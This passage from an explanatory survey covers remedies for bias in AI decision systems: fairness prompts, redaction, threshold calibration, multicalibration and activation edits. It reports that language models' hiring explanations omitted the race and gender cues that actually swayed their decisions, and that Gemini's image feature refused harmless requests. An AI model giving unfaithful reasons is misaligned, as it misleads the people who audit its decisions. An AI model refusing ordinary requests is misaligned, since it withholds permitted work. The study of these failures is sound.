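| Look at a redacted copy in the same conversation and judge only that | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind decisions. The first three instructions only partly reduced the differences between groups, and both models still favoured Black people. With the redacted copy, no significant difference between groups remained, but the decisions were still far from the blind ones. A distance of 3.85 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 98%, though a model that is already nearly certain would still give the same answer.

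These results conflict less with Tamkin's than they seem to. Suppose three applicants have blind scores of −1, 0 and 1 in log-odds, and an instruction raises them to 2, 3 and 4. The old and new scores are perfectly correlated, and if every group's scores rise equally, no gap opens. But the first applicant goes from a probable "no" to a probable "yes". Tamkin's team measured the gap between groups and the correlation with the model's original decisions, and this kind of shift would not show up in either. Christian and Mazor did find such shifts. Both models were more likely to say "yes" when told to ignore race and gender than when they were blind to them. An employer who checks only the gap could therefore miss a change in how many people the system accepts.

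### Removing names and other signals

Removing a name is more reliable than telling a model to ignore it, because the model can't react to a name it never receives. But the rest of the file may contain proxies for group membership.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, made 40 versions of each of 100 nameless résumés written for jobs in Singapore. The versions had the same qualifications but different languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The 18 models they tested tended to favour the versions that suggested a Chinese or Caucasian man. Asking the models for a short explanation before the verdict did not reliably reduce the disparities and sometimes widened them.

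Gemini 3 Flash identified ethnicity almost perfectly from the full résumés (0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and still did so when languages were the only clue left. When the researchers removed the languages too, its score fell to 0.13. This might suggest that an employer need only delete the line about languages.

*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested that idea with 620 résumés that all listed English as the only language. Nine models still identified the intended ethnic background 75.7% of the time from details such as community work and interests. They were always right when the clues were obvious, and right 9% to 69% of the time when the clues were faint. However, these inferences had no detectable effect on hiring. Any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was smaller than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale.

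Chen and Xiao also found that the wording of a test can create a gap by itself. When the models had to pick a winner from each pair of résumés, a comparison with Anglo candidates gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which would normally suggest severe discrimination. But the models were mostly choosing whichever résumé came first. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of pairs, and the apparent gap disappeared.

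This can't explain the results in Singapore, because Tan and colleagues allowed ties and presented each pair in both orders. But their shortlisting test magnifies small differences, because a résumé that scores one point below the best misses the shortlist. The two studies also used different models, jobs and clues. Together they suggest that an employer should measure whether a proxy changes decisions, rather than assume it does because a model can detect it.

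Removing the name from a résumé after a language model has written it may not hide the applicant's gender. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had models write German résumés from 30 real job-seeker profiles, each combined with 40 different names. They then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles, so that "Beraterin" (a female consultant) became "Berater". A simple classifier could still reliably tell the men's résumés from the women's, because the models had chosen slightly different words for each, even among formally gender-neutral words. Ethnicity left a much weaker trace. It is safer to remove the name before the model writes anything.

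### Asking again

The last of the four remedies applies the method of counterfactual pairs to a live case. The organisation changes the group signal in a second copy of the file, sends it to the model in a new conversation, and compares the two answers. If the answers differ, the organisation can refer the case to a person or average the scores. Suppose an applicant scores 0.62 with a White-sounding name and 0.56 with a Black-sounding one. The average is 0.59 whichever of the two names is real.

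This remedy catches a reaction to the name in an individual case, which the other three do not. It costs at least twice as much, misses any proxy the organisation didn't change, and can't show which of the two answers was better.

Models may also give different answers to the same prompt. If 5% of decisions change when the prompt stays the same, a rate of 6% after changing the name is weak evidence of bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) allows for this by comparing the effect of a patient's race or sex on the model's medical advice with the variation across repeated runs.

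Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of themselves, which would see only what the first copy passed on, so the first copy could leave out any sign of race or gender. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. GPT-4.1 never mentioned race or gender outright in these requests, but a third of them contained gendered pronouns. An organisation would do better to redact every file itself before sending it to the model.

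### Prompts for fairer explanations

A model can make the same decision about two people but explain it more fully or more kindly to one of them. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models scenarios in hiring, medicine, credit and law. Each prompt stated the decision and asked only for a justification. The two prompts in each pair differed only in the person's demographic details, such as the name. Women received explanations that averaged 17 words longer than men's. Muslims received fewer distinct reasons than Christians, though only eight scenarios tested religion.

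Veldanda then tried two prefixes on the two models with the largest disparities, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 120B. In the "blind" prefix, Veldanda told the model to ignore personal characteristics and use only objective facts. In the "fairness" prefix, Veldanda asked for equally detailed and respectful explanations for everyone. Both prefixes reduced the disparity in how much an explanation changes when the model has to justify the opposite decision, by 78% to 95%. Neither significantly reduced disparities in length, tone or hedging (the use of words like "perhaps"). With the blind prefix, the average difference in length for Qwen3 rose from 74 words to 101, although this increase could be due to chance.

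The large reduction may not be an improvement. If the prefixes made every explanation vague, the explanations would hardly change with the decision for anyone, and the disparity would shrink. The study had no human readers to check this. Its main measures also ignore direction, so a difference of 20 words counts as a disparity whichever person gets the longer text. Two names from the same group would probably produce some disparity too, so some of the remaining disparity may be ordinary variation.

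### Gemini's image generator

In February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini app that could create pictures of people. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes the outrage over the feature's images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over its apparent refusal to show white people. Google stopped the feature from generating people about three weeks after launch. In a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that some responses had "shown bias".

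Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gives the company's own account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He names two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

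Showing a range of people was a reasonable aim for a request such as "football players", which leaves ethnicity open. Raghavan notes that users around the world probably don't want to see only one type of person. But when the request names a group, or a historical setting largely determines it, the same rule produces a false picture. A better rule would vary the people only when neither the request nor its setting determines who should appear. Raghavan calls the measure "tuning" and does not say whether Google changed the model itself or added hidden instructions to users' prompts. A blanket rule to diversify would carry the same risk with either method.

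## The view that the gap is made at the decision threshold

A model can rank people equally well in two groups and still produce a gap once someone picks a threshold. Suppose a lender's model scores everyone in group B 0.1 lower than equally reliable applicants in group A. The order within each group is right, but a shared threshold of 0.5 refuses some people in group B who are as reliable as people in group A who get loans. If the lender lowers group B's threshold to 0.4, the gap disappears and nobody in group A loses a loan.

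People who hold this view think many group disparities arise at the decision threshold. The chest X-ray models described earlier fit this pattern. The remedy, threshold calibration, works on finished scores, so an organisation can use it on a system it bought and cannot retrain.

### Three adjustments with the same name

People use "threshold calibration" for three different adjustments.

Group recalibration changes the scores. If 60% of the people in group B with a score of 0.5 repay, the developer changes that score to 0.6 for group B and corrects the group's other scores in the same way. Two common methods are Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from old scores to new ones, and isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. Afterwards, a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of repayment in either group.

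Group thresholds leave the scores alone and give each group its own cut-off, such as 0.5 for group A and 0.4 for group B.

Moving the common threshold changes the cut-off for everyone, so it doesn't require knowing anyone's group membership. British police have tried this with face matching. It can narrow the gap between groups in one kind of error, but it usually causes more errors of the other kind. At either extreme, every gap disappears because everyone gets the same decision.

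Group recalibration followed by a shared threshold has the same effect as setting a particular threshold for each group. With a shared threshold of 0.6, for example, the people in group B whose old score was 0.5 get a loan after recalibration. Recalibration puts the cut-off at the same chance of repayment in each group, while a developer who sets group thresholds directly can aim for equal error rates instead.

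*Fairness Theatre* (2026) reports tests of all three adjustments on an early-warning system for students. GetFair searched for the single threshold that maximised λ × fairness + (1 − λ) × accuracy. Even when λ was 0.7 or more, the search settled near 0.50 and effectively reproduced the calibrated baseline. Recalibrating each group's scores separately also reproduced the baseline for all well-represented groups, presumably because their scores were already calibrated. The third method considered only students with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and gave favourable predictions to those in the "deprived" group and unfavourable ones to the rest. This amounts to a threshold of 0.4 for one group and 0.6 for the other.

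### Why calibrated scores give unequal error rates

Suppose groups C and D each have 1,000 applicants, half of whom would repay. In group C, 500 people score 0.9 and 500 score 0.1. In group D, 500 score 0.6 and 500 score 0.4. The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, and the lender approves everyone above 0.5.

| Measure | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 450 of 500 = 90% | 300 of 500 = 60% |
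| False positive rate | 50 of 500 = 10% | 200 of 500 = 40% |
| Share of approvals repaid | 450 of 500 = 90% | 300 of 500 = 60% |

The error rates differ because the model is much less certain about group D. Everyone the lender approves in group D has a calibrated score of 0.6, so four in ten of those approvals are wrong. Recalibrating would not change this, because the scores are already calibrated.

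Error rates can also differ because one group has more people with high scores, as in the earlier story of strong and weak files.

### The incompatibility result

When base rates differ, some gap is unavoidable, and a short calculation shows its size. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number of correct approvals is TPR × p × N. Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of approvals that are correct. Then there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong approvals for every correct one. Dividing the number of wrong approvals by the (1 − p) × N people who should have been refused gives

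FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × TPR.

Suppose a lender achieves a positive predictive value of 0.85 and a true positive rate of 0.8 in both groups. In the group with a base rate of 0.6, the false positive rate has to be 1.5 × 0.176 × 0.8, or 21%. In the group with a base rate of 0.4, it has to be 0.67 × 0.176 × 0.8, or 9%, so no choice of thresholds can make all three measures equal across the groups.

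Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were true. Of these defendants, 51% of the Black and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. By the equation, those base rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants even if the PPV and true positive rate were the same for both groups.

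How much a gap like this matters depends on how the score is used. If a high-risk rating adds a year to a sentence, false positive rates of 21% and 9% mean that people who would not reoffend serve about six weeks longer on average in the group with the higher rate. If the rating leads to extra help, the same gap could benefit that group. The calculation also depends on the recorded base rates being accurate. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates is label bias.

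Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores before anyone applies a threshold. They considered three conditions: scores should be calibrated in each group, the average score of people who turn out positive should be the same in each group, and the average score of people who turn out negative should be too.

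The core of the argument is short. Let x be the average score of people who repay and y the average score of people who don't. In a group with calibrated scores, the average score equals the base rate p, so

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, or (1 − p) × y = p × (1 − x).

If x and y are the same in both groups, this can hold in only two cases. Either prediction is perfect, with x = 1 and y = 0, or the groups have the same base rate, because p ÷ (1 − p) must equal y ÷ (1 − x) in both.

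These are the only exceptions. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The result applies to human judges as much as to algorithms. Equal base rates make it possible to meet the conditions, for example by giving everyone the same score, but they don't guarantee it. Groups C and D have equal base rates but very unequal errors.

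### From error curves to thresholds

A developer who chooses equal error rates still has to find the thresholds that produce them. Hardt and colleagues begin with an error curve for each group. They lower the threshold from the highest score to the lowest and, at each setting, plot the group's false positive rate on the horizontal axis and true positive rate on the vertical axis. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the lender approves nobody, and ends at the top right, where it approves everyone. The better the scores separate repayers from non-repayers, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner.

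The simpler goal is an equal true positive rate, which they call equal opportunity. It takes four steps:

1. Pick a target true positive rate, such as 90%.
2. Find the threshold on each group's curve that reaches it.
3. Add up the cost of the resulting errors in all groups.
4. Try other targets and keep the cheapest.

If the lender in the opening example leaves group A's threshold alone and lowers group B's until the true positive rates match, it approves 80 more applicants from group B who would repay and 100 more who would default.

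| Measure | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 90% | 70% | 360 of 400 = 90% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 10% | 160 of 600 = 27% |
| Selection rate | 62% | 34% | 520 of 1,000 = 52% |
| Share of approvals repaid | 87% | 82% | 360 of 520 = 69% |
| Accuracy | 86% | 82% | 80% |

The change gives loans to 80 more people who will repay and 100 more who will default. Those who default may end up worse off than if they had been refused. The 180 extra loans cost the lender the profit on 20 good loans if a bad loan loses as much as a good one earns, and the profit on 520 if it loses six times as much. The cheapest target for the lender might therefore lie between 70% and 90%, in which case some of group A's repayers would no longer get loans.

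Equalized odds is stricter because it also requires equal false positive rates. All groups must then be at the same point on the graph, but two groups' curves may meet only at the ends, where the lender approves everyone or nobody. Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomising. The lender uses two thresholds for a group, approves everyone above both, refuses everyone below both, and approves some of the people in between at random. Randomising can move a group to points below its curve but never above it, so the group with the least predictive scores sets the limit for everyone.

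To equalize error rates between groups C and D, the lender has to make its decisions about group C less accurate, because it can't bring group D up to group C's error rates. It does this by approving a random 62.5% of the people in group C with a score of 0.9 and 37.5% of those with a score of 0.1. Group C's true positive rate falls from 90% to 60% and its false positive rate rises from 10% to 40%, which makes the two groups' error rates equal without making anyone in group D better off.

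Hardt and colleagues calculated the cost of each rule using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They assumed that a loan makes money if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, and compared four rules against a baseline that used the most profitable threshold for each racial group.

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal true positive rates | 92.8% |
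| Equal true and false positive rates | 80.2% |
| Equal selection rates | 69.8% |

Among people who would not default, Black borrowers had a much harder time getting a loan than others when one threshold applied to everyone, and an easier time when selection rates were equal across groups. The scores were also less predictive for minority groups than for white borrowers, which is why equalized odds cost the lender so much more than equal opportunity. The percentages are a poor guide to what a real lender would lose, because the study counted a default on any of a person's accounts, which is far more common than a default on one new loan.

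The paper argues that the lender should bear the cost, because the lender can pay for better data on the groups it predicts badly and the applicants cannot. Under equal opportunity, any improvement in the scores makes the rule cheaper for the lender to follow.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reviews which decision rules best meet each definition of fairness. Separate thresholds for each group are best for equalising selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates. But if the share of approvals that turn out to be correct must be equal across groups, a decision-maker may do best by approving the "worst" members of one group. Suppose a small group's approved applicants repay more often than a large group's. The lender can equalise the two repayment rates by refusing the small group's best applicants, which may cost less than turning away borrowers from the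 large group.

Results in medicine are mixed too. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) examines models that predict whether patients will stay in treatment for opioid addiction. The models overestimated the chance that Black patients would leave early. The researchers tried several remedies, including threshold adjustment, which reduced specific gaps but often increased errors for other groups or lowered overall performance.

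### Calibration for many groups at once

Recalibrating by race and then by sex can still leave the scores wrong for Black women, or for women over 60. Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated for a whole collection of overlapping groups at the same time. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, give the usual definition. For each group in the collection, let b be 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. With f for a person's score and y for the outcome, the scores are multicalibrated with error ε if

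Σ over score values r of P(f = r) × |average of b × (f − y) among people with f = r| ≤ ε

for every group.

This definition is weaker for small groups because the sum equals the group's share of the population multiplied by the average error of its scores. With ε at 0.01, scores can be off by an average of 2 percentage points for a group that makes up half the population, and 50 points for a group that makes up 2%.

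The original algorithm alternates between auditing and patching. It rounds the scores to a limited set of values, then looks for a group whose average outcome at one of those values doesn't match it. If 70% of the women over 60 with a score of 0.6 repay, the algorithm raises their scores to 0.7. This may make the scores of an overlapping group less calibrated, so the algorithm audits again and continues until it finds no large mismatch. Each patch reduces the average squared error, so the process eventually stops.

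The audit needs data the model has not trained on, because a flexible model can look perfectly calibrated on examples it has memorised. Examples kept for the audit can't be used for training. Halving ε takes roughly 16 times as much data with the usual algorithms, and about 8 times as much even with the best known method.

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024), Hansen, Devic and colleagues tested whether multicalibration is worth the effort. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. The table shows some of the results. An error of 0.09 roughly means that scores in the worst-calibrated group were off by 9 percentage points on average.

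| Data and model | No adjustment | Original multicalibration algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical survey records, neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Medical survey records, naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
| Online comments, language model | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Product reviews, neural network | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

Naive Bayes is a simple method known for overconfident scores, and almost any recalibration improved it. Neural networks trained on tables of records were already about as well calibrated for each group as multicalibration could make them. Multicalibration helped more with images and text, where it sometimes cut the error by half or more. Isotonic regression often did nearly as well, though it ignores groups and has no settings to tune.

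Multicalibration also had drawbacks. On mortgage data, calibration for the worst group was best when the researchers reserved 40% of the training data for multicalibration, but accuracy was best when they reserved only 10%. The difference in accuracy was about 2%. Many settings of the algorithms brought no improvement, so a developer may have to search for hours to find one that helps.

The later *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) is more favourable, reporting that adjustment after training generally reduced the error further, although some unadjusted models left little room for improvement. Newer methods also avoid rounding the scores at every step. In the approach Globus-Harris and Livni Navon analyse, the developer trains a model in each round with the previous round's score as an extra feature, and rounds only once, at the end.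 They point out that this doesn't remove the need for data, because the models in each round must be more flexible. A developer should therefore first measure calibration in each group, then try isotonic regression, and use multicalibration only if a large error remains.

Even perfect multicalibration would leave the error rates unequal. It is a form of calibration, so the incompatibility result applies to it in full.

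### Detectors of AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text show how much setting a separate threshold for each group can help, and where it fails. A detector scores each text and flags it as machine-written if the score is above a threshold. The groups can be kinds of text, such as short and long, so the detector can identify a text's group from the text itself.

Short texts are a problem because many detectors average a statistic over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text, and an average over a few tokens varies more. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive how much this matters. Suppose a threshold has a false positive rate of α on texts of n₀ tokens, and human texts have the same average score at every length. On texts of n tokens, the rate is

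1 − Φ(z × √(n ÷ n₀)),

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t, and z is the value for which Φ(z) = 1 − α. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts at 200 tokens will flag about 12% at 50 tokens.

They then tested real detectors on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews. For one detector, Binoculars, they compared using a separate threshold for each text length with using a single threshold, set to give a 5% false positive rate on 200-token texts.

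| Length in tokens | False positive rate, single threshold | False positive rate, separate thresholds | True positive rate, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 5.0% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 5.0% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 5.0% | 59.1% |

Separate thresholds removed the gap in false positives between short and long texts. But at 10 tokens the detector caught only a tenth of the machine-written texts. Another detector did no better than chance at that length, flagging 3.7% of machine texts and 4.8% of human ones. Janga and Zhan conclude that tuning the threshold can't fix a detector whose scores barely separate the two kinds of text. They recommend that it give no verdict when a text is too short. If a true positive rate of 80% were required, none of the detectors they tested could give a verdict at any length up to 200 tokens.

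Closing the gap between lengths also left a gap between types of writing. At 50 tokens, one detector's threshold wrongly flagged 13.2% of encyclopedia passages and 0.8% of news passages. The study did not test text by non-native speakers, whose writing some detectors flag more often, so it can't show whether separate thresholds would protect them.

*Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection* (Jung, Fuertes-Panizo and colleagues, 2025) divides texts much more finely, into 60 groups by length, formality, positive or negative tone, and the personality that the style suggests. Its method, FairOPT, starts every group at the same threshold, then adjusts each group's threshold until accuracy is acceptable in all groups and the gaps between them are small enough. Across nine detectors, the gap in false positive rate between the best and worst groups fell from 95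 percentage points to 43, while accuracy stayed at about 63%.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from treating the groups differently. The thresholds FairOPT chose were all between about 0.94 and 0.998, while the single thresholds used for comparison were 0.5 and 0.29. Raising everyone's threshold to 0.98 would also have reduced false positives, but the study doesn't report a test of this. The gap is also partly noise, because the test set had an average of only about 40 human-written texts per group. Even if every group had an underlying false positive rate of 10%, the highest and lowest of 60 estimates from samples that small would typically differ by around 20 points.

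The right adjustment depends on which error matters more. *BAID* (2025) reports that detectors catch a smaller share of machine-written text when it is in dialect or informal English, which suggests a lower threshold for such texts. But a lower threshold would also falsely flag more people who write that way. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) finds almost no excess of false flags on dialect. In its tests, four of six detectors flagged too much formal writing by fluent native speakers, because that writing resembles machine text. A higher threshold for formal prose would falsely flag fewer of these writers but miss a lot of machine-written formal prose.

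### What the remedy needs

Group recalibration and group thresholds require the system to know each person's group when it makes the decision. A lender may not have this information or may not be legally allowed to use it. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) includes a version for systems that don't receive group membership. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses clusters of similar face images in place of groups, and chooses a threshold for each cluster to maximize accuracy in the worst cluster. But the clusters may not match the groups people care about, so someone still has to check the results on faces with known group membership.

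The labels also have to be reliable. If a lender's records wrongly list some of group B's repayments as defaults, recalibrating group B's scores against those records preserves the error. Recalibrating the hospital algorithm on costs would have changed little, because it already predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients.

Each group also needs enough people with known outcomes. If the calibration data include only 50 repayers from a group, an estimated true positive rate of 80% has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. The lender could therefore adjust a threshold to correct a gap of that size when no gap exists. Dividing people into finer groups increases the error, which is why Hansen and colleagues left out any group that made up less than 0.5% of a dataset.

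A threshold also can't add information to a score. The model gives everyone in group D a score of 0.6 or 0.4, so the lender can hardly tell the group's repayers from its non-repayers. To approve 90% of group D's repayers, the lender would have to approve 85% of the non-repayers too. To keep the false positive rate at 10%, it could approve only 15% of the repayers. Only a better score can avoid this trade-off, and that requires new features or better data on group D. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting thresholds only when investing in better features and more data is no longer possible.

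## Do fairness instructions hold up in realistic use?

Tamkin and colleagues nearly closed the gaps between groups by adding a few sentences telling the model not to discriminate, but their test described each applicant in only one invented paragraph. Karvonen and Marks tested whether such instructions still work when the prompt looks more like one an employer would write.

### Adding a real company to the prompt

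Karvonen and Marks took real résumés of information technology workers and made counterfactual pairs by changing the name and pronouns. The model acted as a screening agent and decided whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions:

- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a warning, taken from Tamkin's study, against both favouring and penalising historically disadvantaged groups
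- advice to check for hidden assumptions, such as job requirements that needlessly exclude protected groups
- several paragraphs on fair hiring, which ask for decisions based on evidence relevant to the job.

The simple prompts added little else. The realistic ones named a company and a location and quoted the description of the company's culture from its careers page. Some also said the employer would interview only the top 10% of candidates.

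With the simple prompts, four open models (which anyone can download) had race gaps of about 2 percentage points or less. When the prompt described a job at Meta, all four favoured Black candidates, and the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and it reached 15 points with some individual instructions. The models also favoured women over men, usually by less.

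Small changes to the prompt made the gaps disappear and return. Asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning removed the race gap, but adding the top-10% rule brought it back. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was biasing the decisions, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they deleted it.

Stricter screening may account for part of the increase. Mistral Small accepted 87% of candidates with the simple prompts and 40% with the realistic ones, and a model that accepts nearly everyone can't favour one group by much. The same shift in log-odds that raises a group's acceptance rate from 86% to 88% would raise it from about 38% to 42%. That is a gap of 4 points, so stricter screening alone can't explain the 11-point gap.

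The experiment shows that gaps persist despite fairness instructions, but because every prompt contained one, it doesn't show how large the gaps would have been without them. The realistic prompts also left out much of real hiring. They typically had no detailed job description, the résumés came from a single field, and no recruiter reviewed the model's choices.

### Reasons that leave out race and gender

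An employer may not catch bias by reading the model's reasons. In settings where the decisions were clearly biased, Karvonen and Marks searched the reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender.

In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Changing the name changed the decision on 63 résumés, but the model's longer reasoning never mentioned race or gender in these cases. One résumé described about 20 years of military and government IT work. Under the name Tamika Williams, the model described the skills as transferable and recommended an interview. Under the name Todd Baker, it cited a lack of experience at a modern technology company and recommended rejection.

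*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with résumés from the same study and seven models from 2025. Its software proposes features that might sway a decision, adds or removes each one, and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. A feature counted as unmentioned if the reasoning mentioned it in at most 30% of the decisions that changed. Five of the seven models had unmentioned gaps in favour of women, and five in favour of Black-sounding names, mostly of 3 to 5 points. These gaps are smaller than the earlier ones, probably in part because all the models reasoned before answering.

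Other models did bring up race, with GPT-4.1 mentioning one race-related feature in 6% of its ordinary answers and Grok 4.1 Fast in 67.5%. Grok's answers sometimes described an applicant's background as a point in their favour and sometimes as irrelevant. An employer therefore can't treat a model's explanation as proof of what drove the decision, whether or not it mentions race, and running counterfactual pairs is a more reliable check.

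### How a college can reveal race

Deleting names from résumés may not stop a model from treating racial groups differently, because other details can indicate race. Karvonen and Marks tested this by adding a line to anonymous résumés saying that the candidate was active in a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White and have broadly similar academic standing. When the prompt included Meta's company description, the models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges.

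Anonymisation fails here because the college name that hints at a candidate's race is also part of their qualifications. Deleting it would remove information about education that an employer may have good reason to use. Morehouse is a men's college, so its name also reveals gender.

The colleges differ in prestige and location as well as in the race of their students, and a model might respond to those differences instead. The best evidence that race mattered is that Karvonen and Marks's edit to the models' internals greatly reduced the gap. They built the edit from separate texts that had nothing to do with these colleges.

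### Moving each activation to the midpoint

The edit, affine concept editing, is a variant of the concept erasure described earlier. It works on the same lists of numbers inside the network, called activations. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on short invented descriptions of people from two groups, such as Black and White applicants, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
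2. Subtract one average from the other to get the direction between the groups. Divide each number in the result by its usual spread (its standard deviation), so that naturally large numbers don't dominate, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction, b = ½(r₁ · u + r₂ · u).
4. Whenever the model reads a résumé, replace each activation v with v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

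Suppose the White average is at 4 along the direction and the Black average is at 2, so the midpoint is 3. Activations at 4.5 and 1.8 would both move to 3. Only the component along the direction changes. Karvonen and Marks repeat this for gender, at every layer and every token.

Ordinary erasure would move both activations to 0, far from either group's normal values. In early trials, this damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. Moving activations to the midpoint keeps them within the model's usual range.

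After the edit, race and gender gaps were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5, including in the college test. The table shows what else changed. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Candidates accepted before (realistic prompts) | Candidates accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
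| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The loss on MMLU ranged from 0.1 to 3.7 points. Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points, which is more than the correction of bias can explain, although the study attributes the change in acceptance rates mainly to that correction. If a model favours one of two equally large groups by 12 points, raising the other group to the same level increases the average by 6 points. Doing this for both race and gender would add at most 12 points. The edit apparently also made this model more likely to accept candidates for interviews in general.

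The edit needs access to the model's internals, so employers can't use it on models they reach through a company's website or programming interface. It also covers only race (Black or White) and gender (male or female), not age, which may matter more. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open models choose between two applicants for the same job, and varied one applicant's race, gender and age. All ten models were 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points less likely to pick that applicant when the graduation date implied an age over 45 rather than under 35.

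### Edits that fail when the prompt changes

An earlier attempt at this kind of edit was much less successful. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) gave two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, one-paragraph profiles of university and job applicants. They measured bias by how much the decision varied when the same profile had an Asian, Black, Latino or White name. A score of 0 means the name made no difference, and 50 is the maximum.

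Fairness instructions failed here even when the prompt didn't describe a realistic company. Telling Gemma not to discriminate in hiring raised its bias score from 8.6 to 20.3. Telling it that affirmative action should not affect the decision lowered the score to 0, but only because the model then rejected every applicant.

Nguyen and Tan then searched for the part of the activations that carried race and replaced it with its average over all applicants. This lowered Gemma's score from 13.5 to 5.8 in admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring. An edit developed on admissions also worked on hiring. But when they formatted the same admissions profile as a bulleted list, the edit cut the acceptance rate from 41% to about 4%.

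Karvonen and Marks knew of this problem, so they built their edit from invented paragraphs and then tested it on real résumés. Their better results could come from their method, which shifted activations along a single direction per attribute at every layer, while Nguyen and Tan replaced a 500-dimensional part of Gemma's activations at one layer. The results could also come from model size, since Karvonen and Marks used models four to fourteen times as large. No experiment has separated these explanations, so a developer should retest an edited model whenever the prompt changes, and check the acceptance rate as well as the gap between groups.

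### An instruction and a name filter in Japan

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested the same prompts with and without a fairness instruction, a comparison missing from the work of Karvonen and Marks. They had a language model turn 60 American résumés into *rirekisho*, the standard Japanese format, and made versions of each with 12 male and 12 female first names, all with the surname Sato. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 2026, then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs at invented Japanese companies.

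Women scored 0.16 points higher on average, equivalent to one extra point for about one woman in six. GPT-4o favored women most, followed by Claude, while Llama 3.3 showed no significant preference. Women also scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture. They hold only about 11% of managerial positions in Japan, so the models were evidently not reproducing local hiring patterns.

The instruction told the models to disregard the name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The average difference fell from 0.16 to 0.14 points, which could easily be chance. The study's margin of error allows for a reduction of up to 0.07 points, which is still less than half of the gap. The researchers tried only one wording.

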